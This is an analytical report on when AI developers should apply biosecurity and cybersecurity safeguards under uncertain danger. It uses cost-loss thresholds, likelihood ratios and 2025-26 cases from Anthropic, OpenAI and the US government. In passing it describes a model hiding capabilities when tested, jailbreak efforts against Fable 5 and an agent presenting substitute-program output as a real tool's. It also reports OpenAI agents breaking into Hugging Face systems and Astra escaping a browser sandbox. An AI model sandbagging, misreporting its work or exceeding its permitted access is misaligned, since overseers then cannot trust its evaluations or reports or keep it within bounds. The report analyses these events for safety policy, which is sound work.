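Righetti's range of $10 billion to $1 trillion would put the threshold for the $1 billion filter between 22% for the lowest figure and 0.22% for the highest. The threshold also depends on how much of the 89% is due to the filter rather than DNA screening. In the first row, it would be 1.1% if all of the 89% were due to the filter, and 11% if a tenth were.

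These thresholds are too uncertain to settle a close case. A developer that put p at 5% could justify either using or omitting the $1 billion filter, depending on which row it chose. If p were 30%, the filter would be justified under every row. If the filter cost $100 million instead, it would be justified at 5% even with the six experts' figures.

The p in this calculation has to be the probability of the capability that Righetti described, including a tenfold increase in the share of graduates who can make a virus. The companies' own capability thresholds are vaguer. A model could reach OpenAI's "High" level by giving a novice "meaningful" help while raising that share from 1% to only 3%. A developer that combined its probability of reaching "High" with the $100 billion loss would switch the filter on too readily, because that figure is the loss from the more dangerous capability.

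### When unprotected models are available

A filter on one model prevents little harm if an attacker can use an equally good model without one. The survey avoided this problem by assumption. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* explains that the 0.4% estimate applies if the most advanced models all have to be proprietary, with their weights kept private. No such requirement exists at present. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's filter.

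Suppose that a share u of the people whom the filter would have stopped simply switch to an unprotected model and do as well with it. The filter then averts only (1 − u)eL, and the threshold becomes

p* = C/[(1 − u)eL].

The threshold rises from 2.2% to 4.5% if half of them switch, and to 11% if 80% do. If all of them switch, the filter is not worth having at any probability.

How many people could switch depends on how far open models are behind closed ones in biology. Even a lead of a few months can make a filter worthwhile. While the lead lasts, nobody can get the same help elsewhere, so u is low and the original threshold roughly applies. When an open model catches up, the developer can remove the filter if it no longer does any good. A short lead makes the costs of building and testing the filter harder to justify, because it has only a few months to avert harm instead of a year or more.

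Developers also keep releasing better models, and the loss for each one should include only the harm it adds to what people could already do with open models. If an open model already gives novices most of the help they need, a slightly better closed model adds little harm, so its threshold is high. If the new model is the first to get novices past a step where they usually fail, L could be almost the whole $100 billion.

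Some attackers would not switch even when they could. Running a very large model takes expensive hardware or a company willing to host it, and many people would not know which model to choose. So u is probably below 1 even after an open model has caught up, but there is no good estimate of how far below.

The same reasoning applies among companies that keep their weights private. Suppose that five of them have equally capable models and that attackers will go to any model without a filter. The first company to add a filter then prevents nothing, while the fifth prevents all of the harm that filters can prevent. Each company can therefore say truthfully that its own filter is useless while the others have none, even though filters at all five would avert $45 billion a year if the models have the capability. This is a reason for a shared rule, and for treating $45 billion as the value of a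 policy that everyone follows rather than of one company's decision.

### The developer's own threshold and society's

The 2.2% threshold is based on costs and harms to everyone. A company that counted only its own would calculate a much higher threshold, because it bears most of the cost of the filter but would suffer little of the loss.

The company pays for all of the extra computing and loses some customers whose questions it blocks. Suppose these costs come to $800 million of the $1 billion. After an epidemic, a court might order the company to pay for the deaths, and *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023) suggests that the damages could exceed the value of any single company. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, so it leaves any harm beyond that out of its private calculation.

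Suppose the company is worth $1 trillion and would certainly lose all of it after an epidemic its model helped cause. A capable model adds 0.9 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic, so the company's expected loss is $9 billion a year. The filter would avert 45% of that, or about $4 billion. The company's private threshold is therefore $800 million divided by $4 billion, or 20%, which is about nine times society's threshold.

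A company worth $100 billion has less to lose. A filter costing the same $800 million would protect only about $400 million of the company's expected value each year, so the company would leave it off even if it were certain that its model was dangerous. Investigators might also fail to identify the model an attacker had used, which would raise both companies' thresholds further.

Other pressures lower the probability of danger at which a company would act. One attack could bring harsh regulation for the whole industry, and a company known for careless safety decisions might lose customers and staff long before any attack. Its managers may also not want to contribute to mass death. The private calculation is therefore more useful as a warning about incentives than as a prediction of what any particular company will do.

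Unprotected rival models and private incentives both raise a company's threshold, but only the availability of rival models is a good reason for a higher one. If attackers can easily switch to a rival model, the filter prevents less harm, and a company that cared equally about everyone would take that into account. A company that bears only part of the loss to society, however, has a reason to leave the filter off even when society would benefit from it. Governments can narrow the gap between private and social losses by requiring the filter or by making companies insure against the damage.

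Cheaper filters also narrow the gap. If the company's share of the cost fell from $800 million to $80 million, the trillion-dollar company's private threshold would drop from 20% to 2%. The company would then switch the filter on out of self-interest at about the probability that justifies the $1 billion filter for society.

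## When to test further and what it takes to withhold a safeguard

Another test takes money and time, and its result may not change the decision about a safeguard, though a developer that is unsure whether its model is dangerous will often want one. Most snow forecasts, for example, were useless to an institution that should have paid for overtime at any probability above 0.4%. Medicine has a rule for when a test is worth running, and similar arithmetic shows how much evidence a developer needs before it can leave a cheap safeguard off.

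### The range in which a test is worthwhile

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer considered a doctor with three options: withhold treatment, treat at once, or test the patient and treat only if the result is positive. The best option depends partly on how accurate the test is. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of sick patients who test positive, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of healthy patients who test negative. The term t combines the cost of the test with any harm it does to the patient. B and H are again the net benefit of treating a sick patient and the net harm of treating a healthy one.

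Compared with withholding treatment, testing gains B for each sick patient it detects and loses H for each healthy patient it wrongly flags. The average gain is pSeB − (1 − p)(1 − Sp)H − t, which is zero at the testing threshold:

p = [(1 − Sp)H + t] / [(1 − Sp)H + SeB].

Compared with treating everybody, testing spares the healthy patients who test negative but leaves some sick patients untreated. The average gain is then (1 − p)SpH − p(1 − Se)B − t, which is zero at the test-treatment threshold:

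p = [SpH − t] / [SpH + (1 − Se)B].

The doctor should withhold treatment below the testing threshold, treat without testing above the test-treatment threshold, and test in between.

The table applies both formulas to a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 and a treatment benefit of 100. The last column shows the range if the same test cost nothing.

| Harm of treating a healthy patient | Treatment threshold with no test | Testing range if the test costs 0.5 | Testing range if the test is free |
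|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 1.6% to 45% | 1.1% to 47% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.7% to 3.7% | 0.1% to 8.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | None | 0.06% to 4.3% |

Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of being ill. If the harm of unnecessary treatment is 10, treating at once gains only 1 on average, while testing first gains 7.6. If the harm is 1, treating at once gains 9.1 and testing first gains 8.4, so the doctor should skip the test.

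When the harm falls to 0.5, the testing range vanishes. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, show why. A test is most valuable when the probability of disease is exactly at the treatment threshold, because that is where the doctor has least reason to prefer either action. Its value there is

p*(Se + Sp − 1)B − t.

If the harm of unnecessary treatment is 0.5, the first part is 0.40, which is less than the test's burden of 0.5. In this example, the range disappears once that harm is below about 0.63.

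Even a perfect test is worth at most H, because the most it can do is spare a healthy patient an unnecessary treatment. A safeguard that costs less than the test should therefore never be delayed for testing.

A free test can be useless too. In the last row of the table, a patient with a 10% chance of disease who tests negative still has a 1.2% chance of it. This is above the 0.5% treatment threshold, so the doctor should treat regardless of the result. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test* makes the same point about malaria, which can kill young children and is reasonably cheap to treat. Where malaria is common and no test is available, fever alone is reason enough to treat a child. A rapid test is worth using only if its result could change that decision.

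### Protecting first and testing afterwards

These formulas also work for an AI filter. H is the filter's cost if the model is harmless, and B is the harm it averts, minus its cost, if the model is dangerous. In the earlier estimate, the filter averted $45 billion in harm a year. Suppose a developer puts the probability of danger at 5% and has a test that is also 90% accurate, with a result that would stay valid for a year.

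- If the filter costs $1 billion a year, the test is worth up to about $640 million. A negative result would bring the probability down to about 0.6%, below the 2.2% threshold, and the developer could save the cost of the filter.
- If the filter costs $100 million a year, the test is worth nothing to this decision. The same negative result would leave the probability well above the 0.22% threshold.

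A cheaper filter also lowers the probability of danger above which testing first is pointless. For a free test of this accuracy, that limit is about 17% with the $1 billion filter and 2% with the $100 million one.

The medical formulas assume that the patient goes untreated until the result arrives. This matters little if the test takes ten minutes, but a laboratory trial of an AI model can take months. A developer that has already released the model must decide whether to run the filter in the meantime. At a 5% probability of danger, eight weeks without the filter would cost about $350 million in expected harm, while eight weeks with it would cost about $150 million. Both amounts grow in proportion to the time, so the threshold for the waiting period is the same 2.2%. (A large set-up cost would raise it, because the developer would be paying that cost for only a few weeks of protection.)

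The developer can therefore switch the filter on, run the test, and switch the filter off if the result is reassuring enough. It could also delay the release until the test is finished, but that would usually cost far more than a cheap filter.

Testing is more useful for deciding whether to add the next, costlier safeguard. In the earlier example with a loss of 100, the filter was worth having above a probability of 0.17% and vetted access above 4.5%. If p is 10%, a positive result from the 90% accurate test raises it to 50% and a negative result lowers it to 1.2%. The filter should stay on in either case, but the developer can drop vetted access after a negative result. Averaged over both results, this saves 0.54 before the cost of the test. If the test costs 0.1, it is worth running for this purpose when p is between about 1.1% and 26%.

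### The evidence needed to leave a safeguard off

A developer that wants to leave the filter off needs evidence that brings p below the action threshold. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is not. A reassuring result has a ratio below 1.

The calculation uses odds, which are p/(1 − p). A 20% probability, for example, is odds of 0.25, or one to four. Multiplying the odds before the test by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it, so the ratio needed to reach the threshold is

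[p*/(1 − p*)] / [p/(1 − p)].

| Action threshold | Starting from 5% | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Already below | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

If the developer starts with a 20% probability that the model is dangerous, the reassuring result has to be a little more than twice as likely from a harmless model as from a dangerous one to lower that probability to a 10% threshold. For a 1% threshold, it has to be about 25 times as likely, and for a 0.1% threshold, about 250 times.

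A negative result from the 90% accurate test has a likelihood ratio of 0.11. If the probability of danger starts at 20%, one such result brings it below the 10% threshold, two bring it below 1%, and three bring it below 0.1%. This assumes that the tests fail independently, which is often untrue of tests on the same model.

#### How many clean results a developer needs

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026), a researcher at APIsec Research Labs, applies this reasoning to tests in which people try to get harmful answers out of a model. If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as delaying a harmless one, the developer should release only when the odds of danger are at most 1 to 100. This is the treatment threshold when B/H is 100, a probability of just under 1%. A developer that starts from even odds therefore needs a clean result with a likelihood ratio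 of 0.01 or less.

To find out how many prompts this takes, Kaur compares two hypotheses about how often the model gives a harmful answer. One is an elevated rate, such as 1% of prompts, and the other is half that rate. A result is clean if none of the prompts drew a harmful answer.

| Harm rate if the risk is elevated | Harm rate if the risk is acceptable | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 915 |
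| 0.1% | 0.05% | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 92,097 |

The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is enough for the first row but far too few for the others. At a harm rate of 0.1%, 520 clean answers have a likelihood ratio of 0.77, which would lower a 20% probability of danger only to 16%.

Choosing different hypotheses would change these numbers, but not enough to make small tests adequate for rare harms. If an acceptable model never gave a harmful answer, the first row would need 459 clean trials instead of 915. A developer that started from a 20% probability of danger instead of 50% would need about 640. The harm rates are assumptions, because few estimates have been published for the most capable models.

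Kaur also assumes that the trials are approximately independent. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the rest. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, the set carries about 29% as much information as the same number of independent prompts. The developer would then need roughly 3,100 prompts to match 915 independent ones.

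Skilled testers can do much better than a fixed list. Suppose an expert who adapts each question to the last answer would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. Kaur calculates that three such campaigns, all failed, would meet the standard that takes 915 prompts in the table. Each campaign counts as one trial, however many questions the expert asks, and a new campaign has to start from scratch.

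A failed campaign is informative because the two success rates differ. If the expert would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, a failure has a likelihood ratio of only 0.67. Developers can measure the first rate by trying the same method on a model that certainly has the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the rate. Without it, outsiders cannot tell how much evidence a clean result provides.

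Repeating the tests also doesn't help if they all share a flaw. The testers might not know the best way to use the model, or the model might recognise that it is being tested and hide what it can do. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a dangerous model would pass every test because of such a flaw. The likelihood ratio can then never fall below 0.05, so a developer that starts with a 20% probability of danger can never get below about 1.2%, however many clean results it gets. To bring the probability lower, it would have to find a different kind of evidence or show that the flaw is less likely.

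### A null result from a laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a null result can lower p. The trial, run in the summer of 2025 with 153 novices, found no significant benefit from AI. Participants worked without instruction for up to 39 four-hour sessions, using harmless materials. The models' safety classifiers were switched off.

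Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for roughly 40% and 19%. Because so few people succeeded, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%.

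These chances give a likelihood ratio if we assume that a dangerous model triples a novice's odds of success and a harmless one has no effect. A dangerous model would then produce a null result 27% of the time. A harmless model would do so about 95% of the time, because the researchers accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.27/0.95, or about 0.28.

A developer that started with p at 20% would lower it to 6.6%. That is below a 10% threshold, so the trial would justify leaving off a fairly expensive safeguard, but it is several times a 1% threshold, so a cheap safeguard should stay on. If doubling the odds is enough to count as dangerous, the ratio is 0.67 and p falls only to 14%.

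The trial's detailed results are mixed. The group with AI did slightly worse on the main measure, which is more reassuring than a non-significant result alone. Calculated from the exact numbers who succeeded, the likelihood ratio for a tripling is about 0.16, which would lower p from 20% to about 4%. However, the group with AI got further through the tasks, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

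More participants would help only up to a point. Hong and colleagues designed the trial to have a 90% chance of detecting the effect they expected, a common standard in medical research. If it had gone to plan and found no effect, the ratio would have been about 0.11 and p would have fallen from 20% to 2.6%. To bring p down to 1%, a trial would need about a 96% chance of detecting a dangerous model, and to bring it down to 0.1%, about 99.6%.

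The trial is much stronger evidence against the capability behind the $100 billion loss estimate, which assumed that AI makes roughly ten times as many graduates able to make a virus. An effect that large would almost certainly have shown up among these participants. The remaining doubt is mostly about whether they were a good guide to what a determined attacker could do:

- They had four hours of training in using AI models, and 40% of those with access to AI never uploaded an image for a model to analyse.
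- They had eight weeks, and could not continue the work at home.
- They used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones.

Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. Suppose the first two limitations gave a model with the dangerous capability a 10% chance of looking harmless in such a trial. The null result could then lower a 20% probability only to about 2.4%. That is close to the threshold for the $1 billion filter but more than ten times the threshold for the $100 million one. The result also applies only to the models in the trial, so for a newer model the developer would have to start from a higher probability or run another trial.

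### What Anthropic's policy required before and after testing

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force in the spring of 2025, set out what the company had to show before a model could keep the lighter safeguards. Anthropic describes that version as a minor revision, and the main testing rules date from October 2024, when the company stopped relying on tests it had specified in advance and began to require a full argument that a model was sufficiently far from danger.

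The process began with a quick screen. A new model needed no further tests unless it was "notably more capable" than the last fully tested model, meaning that its performance in risky areas had improved at least as much as would be expected from quadrupling the training compute. Six months of improvements in techniques for using an existing model also triggered full testing.

For a model that needed full testing, Anthropic had to do four things to keep the lighter safeguards:

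1. Make a compelling case that it had identified the most likely and most serious ways someone could misuse the model.
2. Provide strong evidence from tests that the model lacked the necessary skills, and check that a poor score was not due to a badly designed test.
3. Show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get sufficiently useful help from a version without safety training.
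4. Forecast informally how much the results might improve before the next round of tests.

If Anthropic could not show all this, it had to act as though the model had passed the threshold and apply the stronger safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that this could go on for a "substantial period" in which models were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

Anthropic's policy described stronger safeguards as following full testing, and it had no separate rule that let the company skip the tests. But in *Activating ASL3 Protections*, which explains the decision on Claude Opus 4, the company interpreted the policy as allowing it to use a higher standard than it was sure a model needed. On that reading, it could apply the stronger safeguards before it had finished deciding whether the model had passed the threshold.

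Whenever Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards, it still had to do a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model did not need even stronger ones. In biology, the next threshold covered substantial help to a state weapons programme. Testing for the next level is a sensible use of effort if the next set of safeguards is much more expensive, because the results are then more likely to change the decision.

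Anthropic replaced version 2.2 in February 2026, but its later practice also matches the two ends of the testing range. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic may skip expensive studies of models that do not advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. It may also spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if the relevant protections are already in place. The first practice is safe only if the earlier assessment was sound, and the second only if the protections work.

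### Ruling out the top tier for Mythos 5.1

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for the general public, while Mythos has looser restrictions and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1, its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, though it said it was hard to be fully confident of this. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not reached CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons.

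To reach CB-2, a model must be able to replace one of the small number of world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. No short test can measure this directly, so most of the evidence came from people working with the model:

- Biology experts gave the model a median score of 2 out of 4 for the help it provided, where 4 means insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. None of the experts gave it a 4.
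- Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. A third gave it a score of 0, meaning no useful information beyond textbooks or a simple web search.
- In an exercise on protecting a crop from an engineered disease, biologists worked with people skilled in using AI. Graders could not reliably tell the work of specialist teams from that of generalist ones, and seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

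The last result is some evidence that the model can make up for missing expertise. Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on the model's weaknesses. The model rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, and made mistakes that took considerable expertise to notice.

An outside review of the published evidence also concluded that the model had probably not reached CB-2, but found the case for this weaker than it should be. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the human evaluations, including only three for chemical weapons. Those three disagreed, which suggests that one expert's score is a noisy measure.

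Suppose that three experts judge a model independently, and that each would have an even chance of giving the top score to a model that had reached CB-2 and would never give it to a weaker one. The chance that all three would miss a dangerous model is one in eight, so if none of them gave the top score, a 20% probability of danger would fall to about 3%. It would take five experts to get below 1% and eight to get below 0.1%, and more if they all had the same difficulty getting good work out of the model.

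The reviewers also raised that last problem about an automated test. In a task on designing RNA sequences, human participants had two to three hours, while the model had a two-hour limit on its use of tools and one million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), which would cost about $50. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. They recommended giving the model more tokens or publishing how its score changed as the token limit rose. If the score was still rising at the limit, the test would understate what a well-funded team could achieve.

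The reviewers were most concerned that Anthropic had reported no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although it had given outsiders access to assess other kinds of risk. So much of the evidence was expert opinion that readers of the published summary could not check how strong it was. They wanted an independent assessor to see the unpublished data, question the company and publish a conclusion.

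The gaps matter less because not all of Anthropic's protection depended on the CB-2 judgement. Anthropic restricted access to advanced biology skills that have both peaceful and harmful uses, as it had for the previous Mythos model, so the judgement only had to justify not adding stronger measures. If those measures are much more expensive, it takes a higher probability of danger to justify them, and Anthropic needs less evidence to omit them than it would have needed to omit the restrictions it applied.

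## What AI developers and the US government did when danger was unproven

In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government all restricted AI models before anyone had settled how dangerous the models were. The companies described their decisions as precautions. They did not publish a probability of danger, an expected loss or a full cost for the safeguards, so nobody can check whether a particular model's probability of danger was above the threshold for acting. Readers can still check whether the decisions fit the rule that weak evidence is enough to justify cheap safeguards, while expensive ones need stronger evidence.

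### Two early designations in biology

Anthropic decided to protect Claude Opus 4 before it knew much about what the model could do. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the biological threshold to need only the lighter safeguards, but it had improved at tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company therefore chose to give its next top model the stronger ASL-3 safeguards, whether or not it had established that the model needed them. Anthropic wanted the safeguards ready before they were required and expected to spend time fixing them once they were in use.

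The test results then supported the decision. Some outside testers said Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Another new model, Claude Sonnet 4, improved less and did not come near the level of concern, so Anthropic did not suspect every new model.

ASL-3 cost more than the filter alone because it included more than 100 controls against theft of the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's secure systems. Because the weight files are very large, this gives the company time to notice a thief copying them. The burden on scientists was smaller than it might have been, because the filter at first covered only biological weapons and organisations that Anthropic had vetted could get exemptions.

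The decision was reversible, but in June 2026 Anthropic was still applying the stronger safeguards because it had been unable to rule out that several later models had crossed the biological threshold. A reversible measure can therefore last for years. This does not much raise the probability of danger needed to justify the measure, since the harm it prevents also builds up over time, but a developer should budget for more than a few months.

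Acting early also gave Anthropic a chance to learn how to run the filter more cheaply, a benefit the cost-loss rule leaves out. If a company learned enough from running a $1 billion filter to save $400 million the following year, the real cost would be $600 million, and the threshold in the earlier estimate would fall from 2.2% to 1.3%.

In July 2025, OpenAI gave a different reason for treating ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology. The new model was only slightly better than its predecessors, but OpenAI considered them already "on the cusp" of the threshold. It argued that several small improvements could together push a model past the threshold. A company that compared each model only with its predecessor might never see a reason to act.

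The improvement was small and uneven. SecureBio tested the agent on ten questions that depended on obscure publications, and it got four right, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. The agent also failed on hard virology questions that o3 usually got wrong. When it couldn't get a protein-design tool to run, it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the tool's.

OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT Agent sorted biology questions into three groups, according to *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, which Teran wrote for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security think tank. OpenAI blocked requests for help with weapons, answered basic science questions freely, and usually gave only general answers to questions with both legitimate and dangerous uses. Much of the burden fell on scientists who asked questions of the last kind. OpenAI could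 loosen these rules at any time because it ran the service.

The rule suggests that OpenAI could have acted earlier. Tests of biological skill are so imprecise that a model judged close to a threshold must have a fair chance, certainly more than a few percent, of being over it. A cheap safeguard was therefore justified for the earlier models too, however OpenAI classified them.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and three necessary tests

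In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and treated it as "High" in cybersecurity. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm, and each had required finding advanced vulnerabilities, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to do damage at scale. OpenAI tested for each of these three skills and set a "canary threshold" on each test. It considered passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a model to be "High".

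GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. It completed 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. The outside evidence was weaker. Irregular, a security company, found that the model solved 86% of one set of network attack challenges but none in a harder set that required planning in several stages.

If the three tests are necessary, a model that fails any of them cannot be "High". Passing all three is stronger evidence of danger when fewer weaker models would also pass. Suppose the probability of danger was 20% before the tests. A pass raises it to 50% if a quarter of weaker models would pass all three, but only to 25% if three-quarters would. Both figures are far above the probability that justifies a cheap safeguard, so OpenAI did not need to know which was right.

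Security professionals use many of the same techniques as attackers, so blocking all such requests would have stopped a lot of legitimate work. OpenAI instead trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests, monitored conversations, and sent some risky traffic to a less capable model. Logged-in users had access to the model's advanced skills by default, but those who often used the riskier ones had to verify their identity. These safeguards put most of the burden on a small group, and OpenAI could relax them later.

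### Mythos 5, above one threshold and near another

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, it treated their shared underlying model as having reached CB-1, which covers known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said it would classify a model this strong as CB-1 unless it had compelling evidence against doing so. It responded with ASL-3-type protections, including the narrow filter.

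Anthropic judged that the model fell short of CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. The strongest evidence that it had reached CB-2 came from an exercise on protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Six biologists, three of them experts in plant disease, each worked with a specialist in using AI. Two of the three non-expert teams outperformed all three expert teams. The teams had 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

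Six teams are too few to settle much. If access to the model had made the two groups equal, non-expert teams would have had a one in five chance of taking both of the top places. If the experts had kept an advantage, the chance would have been lower, perhaps one in 20. On those figures the likelihood ratio is four, which would raise the probability that the groups were equal from, say, 20% to 50%. But this was a single task, and doing well on it is only part of what CB-2 requires.

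Other results suggested less danger. In an exercise on planning a biological catastrophe, all five teams' plans had critical gaps when examined closely. The model rarely produced original ideas, and it sometimes carried out plans after identifying flaws in them.

Anthropic added protection against novel weapons even though it thought Fable had not reached the threshold for them. When a user asked Fable about almost anything in biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This safeguard was therefore much broader than the filter for the threshold that Anthropic treated as reached. Anthropic admitted that the new safeguard was too broad and said it had accepted this to release Fable sooner. The alternative was a delay, which would have kept everyone from using the model, not only biologists.

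Fable's new safeguards, which also covered cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model, affected fewer than 5% of sessions. The narrow filter had blocked a much smaller share, roughly one query in 2,000, although a session can contain many queries. But each interruption was less disruptive, because the user still got an answer from a capable model. Anthropic planned to narrow the safeguards and to give some biologists access without them.

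There were two reasons to act even though the model was judged to be below CB-2. First, the judgement could have been wrong, which is the kind of doubt that p measures. Second, even if it was right, Anthropic thought the model could materially improve a well-resourced expert team's chances of developing a novel weapon. The simple rule treats a model as either dangerous or harmless, but a developer can account for a somewhat dangerous model by adding a third state with a smaller loss.

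Anthropic left out some protections that might have helped. It kept its existing security against theft, while saying that a determined and sophisticated state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected model.

### The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models

Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models. The ban applied to citizens of allied countries and to Anthropic's foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic could not easily restrict access by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It reportedly had 90 minutes to comply, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*.

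Officials were mainly worried that people could get around Fable's safeguards. There was little doubt about the underlying model's skill at cyberattacks, since Anthropic had described it as the strongest in the world. In the rule's terms, p was already close to 1 and the dispute was about e, the share of the harm that the safeguards would prevent. In more than 1,000 hours of outside testing, participants in a reward scheme found no universal jailbreak, a method that reliably defeats the safeguards across many requests. But the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short initial test.

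The withdrawal cut off most users for nearly three weeks. It also took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it to find and fix weaknesses in important software, so it may have increased some of the risk it was meant to reduce. Before lifting the ban, the government let a group of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

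The ban on foreign users cost more in practice than the restriction alone would have. Officials should have used the cost of withdrawing the model from everyone, because their order was likely to lead to that. If a total withdrawal costs three times as much as barring foreigners and prevents little extra harm, the probability of danger needed to justify it is nearly three times as high.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that a product reaches people who should not have it. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* notes that Anthropic had added more safeguards by then. These included a classifier that flagged harmless coding requests more often. A stronger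 filter had replaced a withdrawal, as should happen under the rule once the filter is good enough.

The government could reverse the order, and it has kept the right to impose it again, but users could not recover the lost weeks. It is hard to judge whether the order was justified on June 12. Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce undersecretary, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not required to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Agencies that rely on the models or protect infrastructure might have better estimated the harm from withdrawing them. SecureBio called the government's response improvised.

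### The pause on Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, based on expert opinion and a few days of test results.

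OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company tightened its security and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. The company also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training. A filter on customers' requests would not have stopped a thief from stealing the model before its release, or the model from taking harmful actions during testing.

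By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was "Critical". The model had scored 100% on a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of that material in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, the model also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer running it.

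OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. It could end the pause at any time but could not recover the lost time. It also expected the released model's safeguards to interrupt more legitimate work than it wanted. At first, it limited access to the most advanced cyber skills to a small group of testers.

An invented example shows why pausing only some of the work makes sense. Suppose three more weeks of work under the old security would cause $2.5 billion in expected harm if Astra were "Critical".

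- Stopping all work for three weeks costs $500 million and prevents all of that harm, so its threshold is 20%.
- Stopping only the poorly secured work costs $100 million and prevents 90% of the harm, so its threshold is 4.4%.
- Going from the partial pause to the full one costs another $400 million and prevents only another $250 million of harm, so it is not worth doing even if the danger is certain.

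If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have left a "Critical" model under weaker security for 25 days. The later confirmation does not prove that the August decision was right, however, because a bad decision can still turn out well.

#### A separate pause after a real incident

OpenAI also paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved in the break-in.

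OpenAI paused in response to harm that had already happened, so the pause is weak evidence of how it acts on unproven danger. It used the two weeks to isolate its training systems better and expand its monitoring. It kept some larger training runs for future versions of Astra paused for longer, and restarted the main one on August 28.

### Where the decisions fit the rule and where they do not

The less burdensome measures mostly fit the principle that a lower probability of danger justifies acting when protection is less burdensome. OpenAI and Anthropic both switched on filters and monitoring when their evidence was ambiguous, and they limited the burden with exemptions, identity checks and fallbacks to older models. Most of the more burdensome decisions also fit in part. OpenAI paused only the work that lacked security, and Anthropic chose a broad safeguard for Fable over a longer delay.

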